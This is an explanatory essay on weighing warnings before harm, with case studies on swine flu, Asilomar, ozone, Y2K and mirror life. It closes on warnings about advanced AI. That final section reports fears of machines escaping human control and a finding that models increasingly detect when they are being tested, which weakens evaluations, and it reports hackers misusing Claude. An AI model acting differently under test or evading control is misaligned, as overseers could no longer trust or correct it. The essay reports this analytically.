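If each warning has a 5 per cent chance of coming true, the government is right to take precautions every time, even though about 19 out of 20 will look needless afterwards. If the chance is 1 per cent, the government does better to ignore all hundred warnings, even though one of the harms will probably occur and an inquiry will then find that the government had been warned.

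A government that is short of money may also have to skip precautions that are worth their cost. If two precautions cost the same and it can afford only one, it should choose the one that prevents a loss of 10 over the one that prevents a loss of 2.5, even if it fully believes both warnings.

The rule treats one loss of 100 as no worse than a hundred losses of 1. This is reasonable when a government faces many small dangers, but not when nobody would recover from the loss. The probability of harm, p, is also often a guess.

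### What waiting is worth

So far we have assumed that the government must act now or never. Suppose it can instead wait a year for a study that will show for certain whether the harm is coming, and act only if it is. Waiting avoids needless precautions, which saves (1 − p) × C on average. But the delay may reduce the preventable share of the harm from s to t, which adds p × L × (s − t) to the expected loss.

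With a probability of 5 per cent and the other numbers as before, waiting saves 0.95 and costs 5 × (s − t). It is the better choice if at least 31 per cent of the loss is still preventable after the year, down from 50 per cent at the start. If the study has only a one in four chance of giving an answer, waiting is better only if the preventable share falls by less than 5 percentage points. Asbestos was a bad case for waiting because the evidence was people falling ill decades after they breathed the dust.

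Waiting is worth more when one of the choices is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974) examined whether to develop a wilderness when people may later learn its value, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a mine in a wild valley would be worth 10. The untouched valley has a 30 per cent chance of turning out to be worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its average value is 9. A planner who compares only these two values will dig the mine. But if a survey next year will reveal the valley's value, and the delay lowers the mine's value to 9, waiting is worth 15.3 on average (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 9). Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open until the evidence arrives "quasi-option value".

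In this example, waiting means leaving the valley alone. People who want a government to wait for evidence about a new product usually mean that companies should keep selling it in the meantime, which is more like digging the mine. The argument supports delaying whichever step nobody can undo, and sometimes that step is the precaution. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible, for example when the money goes into equipment with only one use. A factory that installs dust filters cannot get its money back if the dust proves harmless.

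*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that the prospect of learning more about a risk is a reason for governments to be more careful now only under rather special conditions. The paper compares two imaginary societies that use a product which may prove toxic and partly stays in the environment. The risk is the same in both, but only one expects research to improve its knowledge of the danger. Better knowledge will help that society avoid pointless sacrifices later, so it can worry less and use more of the product now. But its later use will also depend on what the research finds, which makes its future more uncertain and is a reason to use less now.

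The second effect is larger only if people's "prudence", their tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, is more than twice their aversion to risk. In a common model of preferences, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c, where c is consumption and a higher γ means more aversion to risk, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Someone with γ = 1 would be indifferent to an even bet that either doubled or halved their consumption, so the condition holds only for people who would take this bet. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

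In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, better information lowered the best initial use of the product from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when nobody could remove the accumulated poison. With γ = 2, better information raised the best initial use when the damage was reversible, and could raise or lower it when the damage was irreversible. The prospect of better evidence can therefore justify either more or less caution now, but these results don't show that a society should take no precautions.

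### Collingridge's dilemma

The cost of acting also changes while people wait. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a new technology but can't foresee its effects well. By the time the effects are plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the rule, the estimate of p improves while C rises.

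Leaded petrol is a good example of this. A ban in 1922 would have inconvenienced hardly anyone, but Clark had only a prediction. By the mid-1930s most American petrol contained lead. Collingridge's advice was to prefer technologies that are easy to correct and to avoid depending on a single one. If refiners had kept some ethanol fuel in use, for example, the later switch away from lead might have been cheaper. But keeping alternatives in use also costs money, which has to be spent before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

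### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The American swine flu campaign, one of the few cases that Hansen and Tickner accepted as a genuine false alarm, shows how hard it is to judge whether to wait for more evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed the campaign from files and interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair*, at the request of the health secretary, Joseph Califano.

In January 1976, many recruits fell ill at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey. One refused to go to the hospital and died after an overnight hike. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a swine flu virus in four of the men. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 had no immunity to it. By March, investigators had found 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but no spread between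 people anywhere else in the world.

When the CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March 1976 to discuss swine flu, most privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody gave a number aloud. One of them, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of using it, and got no answer. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memo that combined making the vaccine and giving it to everyone into a single "go or no go" decision. He argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

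The warning became more alarming as it reached more senior officials. When David Mathews, then the health secretary, asked how likely a pandemic was, an aide replied, "Unknown." Mathews then wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976". He had failed to separate the chance that the flu would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each was 2 per cent and they were independent, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500. Mathews later explained that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to bother. Fear of blame therefore pushed officials to act, whereas officials have less reason to act when voters hardly notice prevention.

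President Gerald Ford announced the campaign that month. Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, but stopped on 16 December because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The risk of the syndrome was about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the rate without vaccination, and the risk of death was about 1 in 2 million, or about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. The pandemic never came. The government later paid millions of dollars in damages, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Swine flu 'debacle' of 1976 is recalled*.

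Vaccinating all 213 million Americans at that level of risk would have killed about 107. If the chance of a pandemic was 2 per cent and vaccination could prevent half the deaths, the campaign would on average have saved more lives than it took, as long as the pandemic would have killed more than about 10,700 people without vaccination. So even someone who had known about the side effect might reasonably have chosen to vaccinate if the only alternative was not vaccinating at all.

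But only the manufacturing had such a tight deadline, because flu vaccine was grown in fertilised hens' eggs and the industry was about to slaughter its roosters. Officials could have refrigerated the doses and waited before giving injections, which can't be undone. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it. Sencer's staff had rejected storing the vaccine because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travellers could spread the flu faster than that. This was a serious argument in March, but by October the world had gone several more months without an outbreak, and officials had never decided how such evidence would change their plan.

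Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar, a colleague who had worked on the campaign, defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They put the budget at $137 million and maintain that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, but concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate. They also recall that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo, where the 1918 deaths are the second fact listed.

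### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

When the government later asked Congress to fund ordinary flu vaccination, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a programme "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". If false alarms generally reduce trust in this way, they do harm beyond the money spent on them.

Researchers have studied the effect of false alarms mostly with American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms, controlling for other factors. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more. Forecasters could not simply have warned less often, because shorter notice raised casualties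 by about as much as false alarms did.

Casualty figures do not show what people did when they heard a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a warning about how they had responded. The odds that someone had taken protective action were about 18 per cent lower for each additional 10 percentage points in their county's false alarm ratio. Yet people in counties with higher ratios did not clearly think that false alarms were more common, and almost two-thirds of respondents rated them as very rare. It is hard to see how false alarms that people don't notice could make them complacent, and the researchers urge caution.

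Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States across four surveys and did not find that false alarms made people less likely to respond to warnings. The actual share of warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people had taken protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have done so. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude. About 58 per cent said they would be more likely to follow the next warning, though 38 per cent said they would second-guess it. People's predictions of their own behaviour are weaker evidence than their past actions, and some respondents may have been recalling warnings from long before.

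Other evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore warnings is just as divided. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The Service made that judgement after the disaster, so hindsight may have influenced it. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment as the first evidence that false alarms make people disregard weather warnings, but Lim and colleagues cite work by researchers at the same university as finding that reducing false alarms did not significantly help. Both findings could be right if only large differences in the false alarm rate affect how people respond.

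People can also tire of warnings about a real danger. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* tracked 17 million mobile devices through more than 3,000 alerts. People sought shelter quickly, but their response weakened over time. The public's response and the government's communications may still have prevented up to 45 per cent of casualties in the first months, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023).

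False alarms probably weaken later warnings, but nobody knows by how much. The effect is especially uncertain for technologies, where warnings are rarer and obeying them requires more than an hour in a basement. The decision rule can include this harm. If each false alarm in the first example did harm worth 0.5 by weakening later warnings, the threshold for acting would rise from 2 per cent to about 3. People may neglect this harm. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, a laboratory experiment by Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, participants did not fully allow for the cost of false alarms when the danger was unlikely.

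### Precautions with risks of their own

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to write into law a rule for acting under uncertainty. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that strong forms of the precautionary principle give no guidance. They forbid an activity until somebody shows that it is safe, but precautions carry risks too, so they would also be forbidden. In his view, people find the principle useful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the others. In 1976 a strong principle would have favoured both vaccinating everyone against a possible pandemic and Alexander's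 view that doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies.

This objection defeats the strong forms, but it is much weaker against the Rio version, which asks only for cost-effective measures and so allows for the risks of the precaution itself. The Rio version's weakness is that it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Gollier and colleagues call it "devoid of practical content", and Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, add that people can misuse it for demagogy or to protect domestic industries. It is still a useful answer to someone like Kehoe, who wanted sales of leaded petrol to continue until somebody proved harm, because even a 5 per cent probability of harm can be more than enough to justify a cheap precaution.

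### How to tell waiting from neglect

An official who is weighing the evidence can look the same from outside as one who is ignoring it, because neither is acting. To tell them apart, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest, based on a question Alexander asked in 1976, that officials state beforehand what evidence would change their course, when it would have to arrive, and what they would do instead. The question was meant for people about to act, but it works equally well for people who want to wait, including those who now want more evidence before regulating AI.

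Califano partly met this standard in 1977, when he put off deciding who should pay for injuries caused by vaccines. He said he would have to decide in a hurry only if the flu virus changed drastically or more manufacturers left the business. He named the events that would force a decision, but he didn't set a date or say what he would decide.

The American government's decision to wait for more evidence on leaded petrol fails the test. The 1926 committee had said what research was needed, but nobody set a deadline for the results. A deadline would have forced officials to notice that no independent evidence was coming, and to decide again using the odds they had.

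## What has made people act before the harm?

Governments took decades to act on lead and asbestos, but people have also given up useful or profitable things because of dangers that nobody had yet seen cause harm. These cases are evidence against the claim that societies learn only from harm. Not all of the warnings have proved correct, however. One of the dangers turned out not to exist, and nobody will be able to check another for years.

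### Biologists halt their own experiments

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and worried that the altered bacteria might spread cancer genes among people. Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he put off the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herb Boyer had made it much easier to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Scientists began telephoning Berg for materials, and he found that some hadn't thought about the dangers of their planned experiments.

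In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that might make microbes toxic, cancer-causing or resistant to antibiotics. Many scientists protested, but everybody observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The following February about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to resume. They had not agreed by the last evening, when the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident. The next morning nearly all of them agreed to resume the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

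The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, issued rules in 1976. The mildest rules required only ordinary good laboratory practice, while the strictest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

The danger of recombinant DNA experiments seems to have been imaginary. Berg writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of them without any documented hazard to public health. Katja Grace reached the same view in an investigation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but found that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known better at the time. MIRI's *New report* (2015) adds that the Asilomar conference seems to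 have improved general laboratory safety.

Asilomar was therefore a false alarm that people acted on. It shows that researchers can stop before anyone is hurt, but it does not count as a correct warning that people heeded. The pause may still have been a good decision, since it held the field back only a little. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee that oversaw the research, estimates the delay at two or three years at most in his foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. Fredrickson points out that the rules also restricted the experiments that could have shown how small the risk was, which is the hot stove effect again. But the NIH kept revising the rules, and relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s.

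Several things made the pause easier. The people who gave the warning would be delaying their own work, so nobody could easily accuse them of wanting to hold back a rival. There were also no products to protect, as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* notes that the techniques had no practical application yet. The NIH could also stop funding anyone who broke the rules.

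The scientists were also careful out of self-interest, because they wanted to keep politicians from writing the rules. They only partly succeeded. Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month halt in 1976 and then passed a local law, but Congress had considered 16 bills by 1978 and passed none. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* describes this kind of voluntary restraint as rare, and more likely when a field is small and the government looks ready to step in. Berg doubts that the same approach would settle newer disputes, where people have money at stake or disagree about ethics.

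### Ozone, before the hole and after it

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere. They drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Because the ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, Molina and Rowland called for a boycott of CFC sprays before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

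The industry attacked the two chemists who had warned about CFCs in 1974, and a trade magazine suggested that they were Soviet agents (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). But in June 1975 Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays, and S. C. Johnson, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Other companies then advertised against sprays that contained them. Switching was easy because the alternatives for most sprays were cheaper. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential sprays in 1978, four years after the warning, whereas Britain's first asbestos rules came 33 years after the warning about asbestos.

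The American ban did not solve the problem. Producers promoted new uses for CFCs, such as in electronics, so total emissions stayed flat from 1975 to 1984 and then rose quickly, according to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025). Most European countries kept using CFC sprays. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that they came across an official European instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer.

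Thirty-four countries agreed on the Vienna Convention in March 1985, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which set limits on CFCs.

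People disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the treaty. According to Benedick, most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had a natural cause. Thirty years of measurements over the middle latitudes, where most people live, had shown no significant loss of ozone. He therefore describes the treaty as a costly precaution against a danger that was still theoretical. According to an essay in The Option Space, however, the chemical industry held off regulation for ten years until the hole made the problem urgent.

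Grevsmühl and Briday (2023), in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, accept that the Montreal Protocol negotiators officially left the ozone hole out of the talks, but show that it was hard to avoid. NASA's coloured maps of the hole appeared in newspapers and on television from late 1985, and Robert Watson, a NASA scientist, showed such pictures to delegates. One delegate compared excluding the hole to a judge striking a remark from the record after the jury has heard it. Press coverage of the hole was still modest compared with that of Challenger or Chernobyl.

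The 1978 US ban on CFC aerosols and the 1985 Vienna Convention both came before British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, so the hole cannot explain either of them. It probably helped to produce the Montreal Protocol, although the United States had supported international controls since 1983. Most of the evidence on this comes from participants' memories, and diplomats may prefer to credit their own foresight while scientists credit the images of the hole.

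The treaty came before there was proof and before doctors could point to any victims, but after the damage had begun. In March 1988 a scientific panel announced that ozone over the northern hemisphere had declined between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs were responsible for the hole. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely only after this announcement. IGSD cites an estimate that faster action on the first warning would have brought recovery about 12 years sooner. It also quotes a forecast that Antarctic ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066.

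The Antarctic measurements also show why an absence of damage is not reassuring. According to Benedick, chlorine there tripled, from 0.6 to about 2 parts per billion, with no visible effect on ozone, and then the ozone collapsed. Anyone waiting for a small loss before acting would not have seen one before the collapse.

The price of replacing CFCs was moderate. In 1987 experts convened by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that new substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for less than $2 a kilogram. DuPont, the largest producer, came to see the substitutes as a new market, and its Freon chief spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market", according to Dialogue Earth. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes leading chemical firms that first opposed a treaty and later helped to make it work. The political scientist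 Karen Litfin saw a chicken-and-egg problem, since companies would not develop substitutes without regulation and many people were unwilling to regulate until substitutes existed. The early ban on CFCs in sprays was a way out because substitutes for that use already existed.

Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that President Reagan's officials argued fiercely over the ozone treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan that they should take out "an insurance policy", because even the doubters agreed that losing the ozone layer would be catastrophic. His argument put the decision rule for precautions in everyday language, and the possible loss does seem to have been large. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* cites an estimate that the ozone treaties will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths in the United States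 by 2100, though the estimate depends on a model of a world without the treaties.

### Blinding lasers and mirror bacteria

In the 1980s Sweden and Switzerland raised the possibility that armies would use lasers to blind enemy soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross brought together eye doctors, lawyers and military experts, and then campaigned for a ban. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable laser for injuring eyes, and the US Army was developing laser weapons. That October a treaty conference in Vienna banned the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

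The ban on blinding lasers took little away from armies. They could still shoot enemy soldiers, and they kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. No army is known to have used lasers to blind soldiers on a large scale since. But the treaty may not be the reason, because armies may not have wanted the weapon much anyway.

The warning about mirror life is more recent. Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might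 therefore spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. They thought nobody could make one for at least a decade and recommended that nobody try. Several of them, including Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells.

Scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Some critics think a mirror bacterium would starve because most of its food would have the wrong handedness. The scientists who gave the warning reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that certain ordinary bacteria can live on these. A more practical disagreement is over where research should stop. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the most efficient way to make large ones would be with a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins. But making a mirror ribosome would also be a big step towards making a mirror cell. In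 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, complained that the international community still had no plan for the danger.

It is too early to count this as a success. The scientists who stopped gave up some interesting research, but nobody has yet had to give up a working product, and nobody can safely test whether the warning is correct. One reason to take the warning seriously is that, as at Asilomar, the people who gave it had something to lose.

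### Was the year 2000 problem a false alarm?

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The American programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971 and again in 1979, with little effect. Most organisations began repairs only in the 1990s. The US Department of Commerce estimated total American spending at about $100 billion, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived.

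Many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Others thought that the repairs had worked. This is the prevention paradox: successful prevention removes the harm that would have proved it necessary. (In public health the name also has another meaning, that a measure can help a whole population while offering very little to each person in it.)

If everybody made repairs, a night without failures is weak evidence about whether the danger was real. It is much stronger evidence in places that did not prepare. The table assumes that the danger was equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that an imaginary danger always produces a night without failures. These assumptions and the other numbers in the table are invented.

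| Where nothing serious went wrong | Chance of serious trouble there if the danger was real | Chance that the danger was real, after a quiet night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An organisation that repaired its computers | 10% | 47% |
| One that did nothing | 90% | 9% |
| One that did nothing but used software that others had repaired | 30% | 41% |

The sceptics' best evidence is that Italy and Russia had few serious Y2K failures, though they started late and spent much less than the United States. The same was true of many small businesses. The Australian economist John Quiggin has argued that most of the spending was unnecessary, and that fixing faults as they appeared would often have been cheaper.

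Defenders of the repairs say these places belong in the third row. These places used fewer computers and bought much of their software from companies that had already corrected it. Countries that started late could also learn from others which systems needed attention.

The date faults were real. In the 1990s a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of his tills, which kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. After the date change, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Ten years later, a different date fault that nobody had caught left some 30 million German bank cards unable to process the year 2010, which caused days of trouble at shops and cash machines but no disaster.

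A bank or telephone company that skipped the repairs would probably have been in serious trouble. The warnings that whole societies would break down look like a false alarm, and some organisations must have paid to check equipment that never used the date. We could judge the danger better if organisations had published what they found. If a company tested 1,000 programs and found 200 that would have failed in January, that result would be evidence of the danger regardless of what happened on the night.

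The paradox is weaker for ozone because scientists could keep measuring the atmosphere, and they saw chlorine rise and then fall after the treaty. Officials who want credit for prevention, or just want to know whether it worked, should probably arrange similar measurements before they start.

### What made it easier to act?

The five cases have some features in common, but none of the features is fully present in all of them.

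| | Few actors | Cheap substitute | Clear line to draw | Trusted messengers | Fixed date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, and one main funder | Partly: safer laboratories and weakened bacteria | Fairly clear, by type of experiment | The researchers themselves | A conference to end the pause |
| Ozone | A few large producers | For sprays at once, for other uses later | Named chemicals | Attacked at first, widely trusted later | No |
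| Blinding lasers | A few armies | Other weapons | Lasers designed to blind permanently | The Red Cross | A treaty conference |
| Year 2000 | No, millions of organisations | No | Dates with two-digit years | Mixed, since some sold repairs | Yes |
| Mirror life | A few laboratories | Partly: some mirror molecules can be made without cells | Disputed | Included researchers in the field | No |

Of these cases, the year 2000 problem cost by far the most to fix and required persuading the most people, but an organisation that ignored it would suffer most of the damage itself. Unlike the two states that share a river, organisations could not gain by waiting for a rival to act first. People had postponed the work since 1971, but the fixed date meant they could not do so indefinitely.

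These features do not guarantee action. Leaded petrol had few manufacturers, a clear line between what to allow and what to forbid, an official warning, and a substitute in ethanol. But General Motors could not patent ethanol, whereas DuPont expected to sell the chemicals that replaced CFCs. So it matters who profits from the substitute, as well as what it costs.

All five cases are also well known because people acted. A proper test would include warnings that had the same features but failed to prompt action, and leaded petrol is unlikely to be the only one.

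### Institutions that do not wait for the next disaster

Most of these successes depended on unusual people or a convenient moment. Some institutions make early action routine, so nobody has to win the argument again for every new hazard.

**Approval before sale** makes the seller prove that a product is safe. American drug law has required some version of this since 1938. In 1960 the manufacturer of thalidomide applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, was worried about gaps in the evidence and reports of nerve damage, and the law allowed her to delay approval while she asked for better evidence. She did not foresee the birth defects, but the drug was still unapproved when they came to light in Europe. About 17 affected children were born in the United States, compared with roughly 10,000 worldwide.

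Approval also keeps good drugs from patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied American laws that sped up drug reviews by charging companies fees. They estimated that quicker access to new drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. A regulator can therefore be too slow even when it makes few mistakes about safety.

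**Confidential reporting** is meant to collect accounts of near misses before the same mistakes cause accidents. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood how low they could safely fly, and the plane hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the FAA set up a reporting system for all airlines and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

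Nobody has measured how many crashes this system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, reports may rise because flying has become more dangerous or just because people are more willing to report. Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. For example, the FAA had a lot of data about close encounters near Reagan National Airport before the 2025 collision.

**Independent investigators** look for causes and leave punishment to others. The National Transportation Safety Board has been separate from the US transport department since the mid-1970s, so it can criticise the FAA without needing permission from a shared superior. It cannot order changes, but it says that about four in five of its recommendations are adopted. That figure indicates the board's influence but not how many lives it has saved, since some of the changes would have happened anyway. Such boards work mostly after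 accidents, and they help later passengers by making sure that people learn more from each crash.

**Rehearsals** are meant to give people the experience of an emergency without the injuries. People give too little weight to rare events they have not seen, and a simulator can show them a hundred engine failures in a week. Some of the best measurements come from childbirth. At Southmead Hospital in Bristol, staff used a dummy to practise what to do when a baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Tim Draycott and colleagues (2008) found that the share of such babies who were injured fell from 9.3 to 2.3 per cent after the training began. The study compared different years at one hospital, so other improvements may have helped. A later randomised trial of emergency training in Scottish maternity units found no clear effect on newborns.

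A rehearsal can also be ignored, like any other warning. In July 2004 American officials practised for "Hurricane Pam", an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. They left with unfinished plans, and a lack of money delayed a follow-up session. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people.

Most of these institutions were founded after people had died. Drug approval followed a poisoning, aviation reporting followed a crash, and the nuclear industry's inspection bodies followed reactor accidents. They apply the lesson of one disaster to hazards that have not yet caused one, but they do not prevent the first disaster.

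The NIH committee on recombinant DNA is an exception because the NIH formed it in 1974, before the technique had hurt anyone. It first met immediately after the Asilomar conference. By about 1982, the risk looked small and the committee had handed most of its remaining oversight to local institutions. Some of the scientists who had asked for the committee were now asking the NIH to abolish it.

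## Have warnings about advanced AI been ignored?

People warned about machines escaping human control decades before anyone could build one capable of it. In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In the journal *Science* in 1960, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that if people rely on a machine they cannot stop in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could design better machines, and hoped it would be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

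Governments had nothing to restrict until OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it would be unfair to say they ignored the earlier warnings. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than the best one then available. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

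Governments also asked for warnings, and about thirty countries backed the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The first full edition, in January 2025, described wide disagreement among experts about whether people could lose control of AI. The second, in February 2026, reported that models had become more likely to detect when someone was testing them, which makes the tests less informative.

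### Warnings from the people who build it

Many people distrust warnings about advanced AI because some of the loudest come from AI companies. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) points out that a company that calls its model dangerous also makes it sound capable. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He meant that leading companies wanted complicated safety rules that younger competitors could not meet.

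At least one warning about AI may have been a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released the full model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. People still disagree about whether holding it back was a mistake. When OpenAI retold the story in 2025, its former policy research head Miles Brundage accused it of "rewriting history". According to Fortune (2025), he thought the new account favoured releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. Robert Kehoe proposed a similar rule for leaded petrol.

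The suspicion that these warnings are marketing is reasonable up to a point. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA stopped their own experiments, whereas the executives who signed the 2023 statement went on building more powerful models. A warning is weaker evidence of sincere belief when the person giving it sacrifices nothing. But Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and many other signatories were academics with no model to sell. An executive's motives are also weak evidence of whether the warning is right.

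### Incidents that changed little

By early 2026 people who warned about AI could point to actual harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, demanded immediate regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was falling for a campaign to regulate freely available AI models out of existence.

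In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to break into several Mexican government agencies. The security company Gambit, which found the evidence, said the hacker had taken about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer records. Mexico's electoral institute, one of the reported targets, said it had found no unauthorised access.

Anthropic closed the accounts involved in both cases, but neither case led to a major new law. Kahn and Forlini report that people often dismissed warnings about AI as hypothetical or alarmist, but that can't fully explain the weak response to attacks that had already happened. A more important reason is probably that a person chose the targets in both cases, so the attacks looked like ordinary hacking with a better tool. The attacks were also poor focusing events because most of the victims were unnamed institutions and nobody could see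 the damage.

Some AI security experts told Kahn and Forlini that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act.

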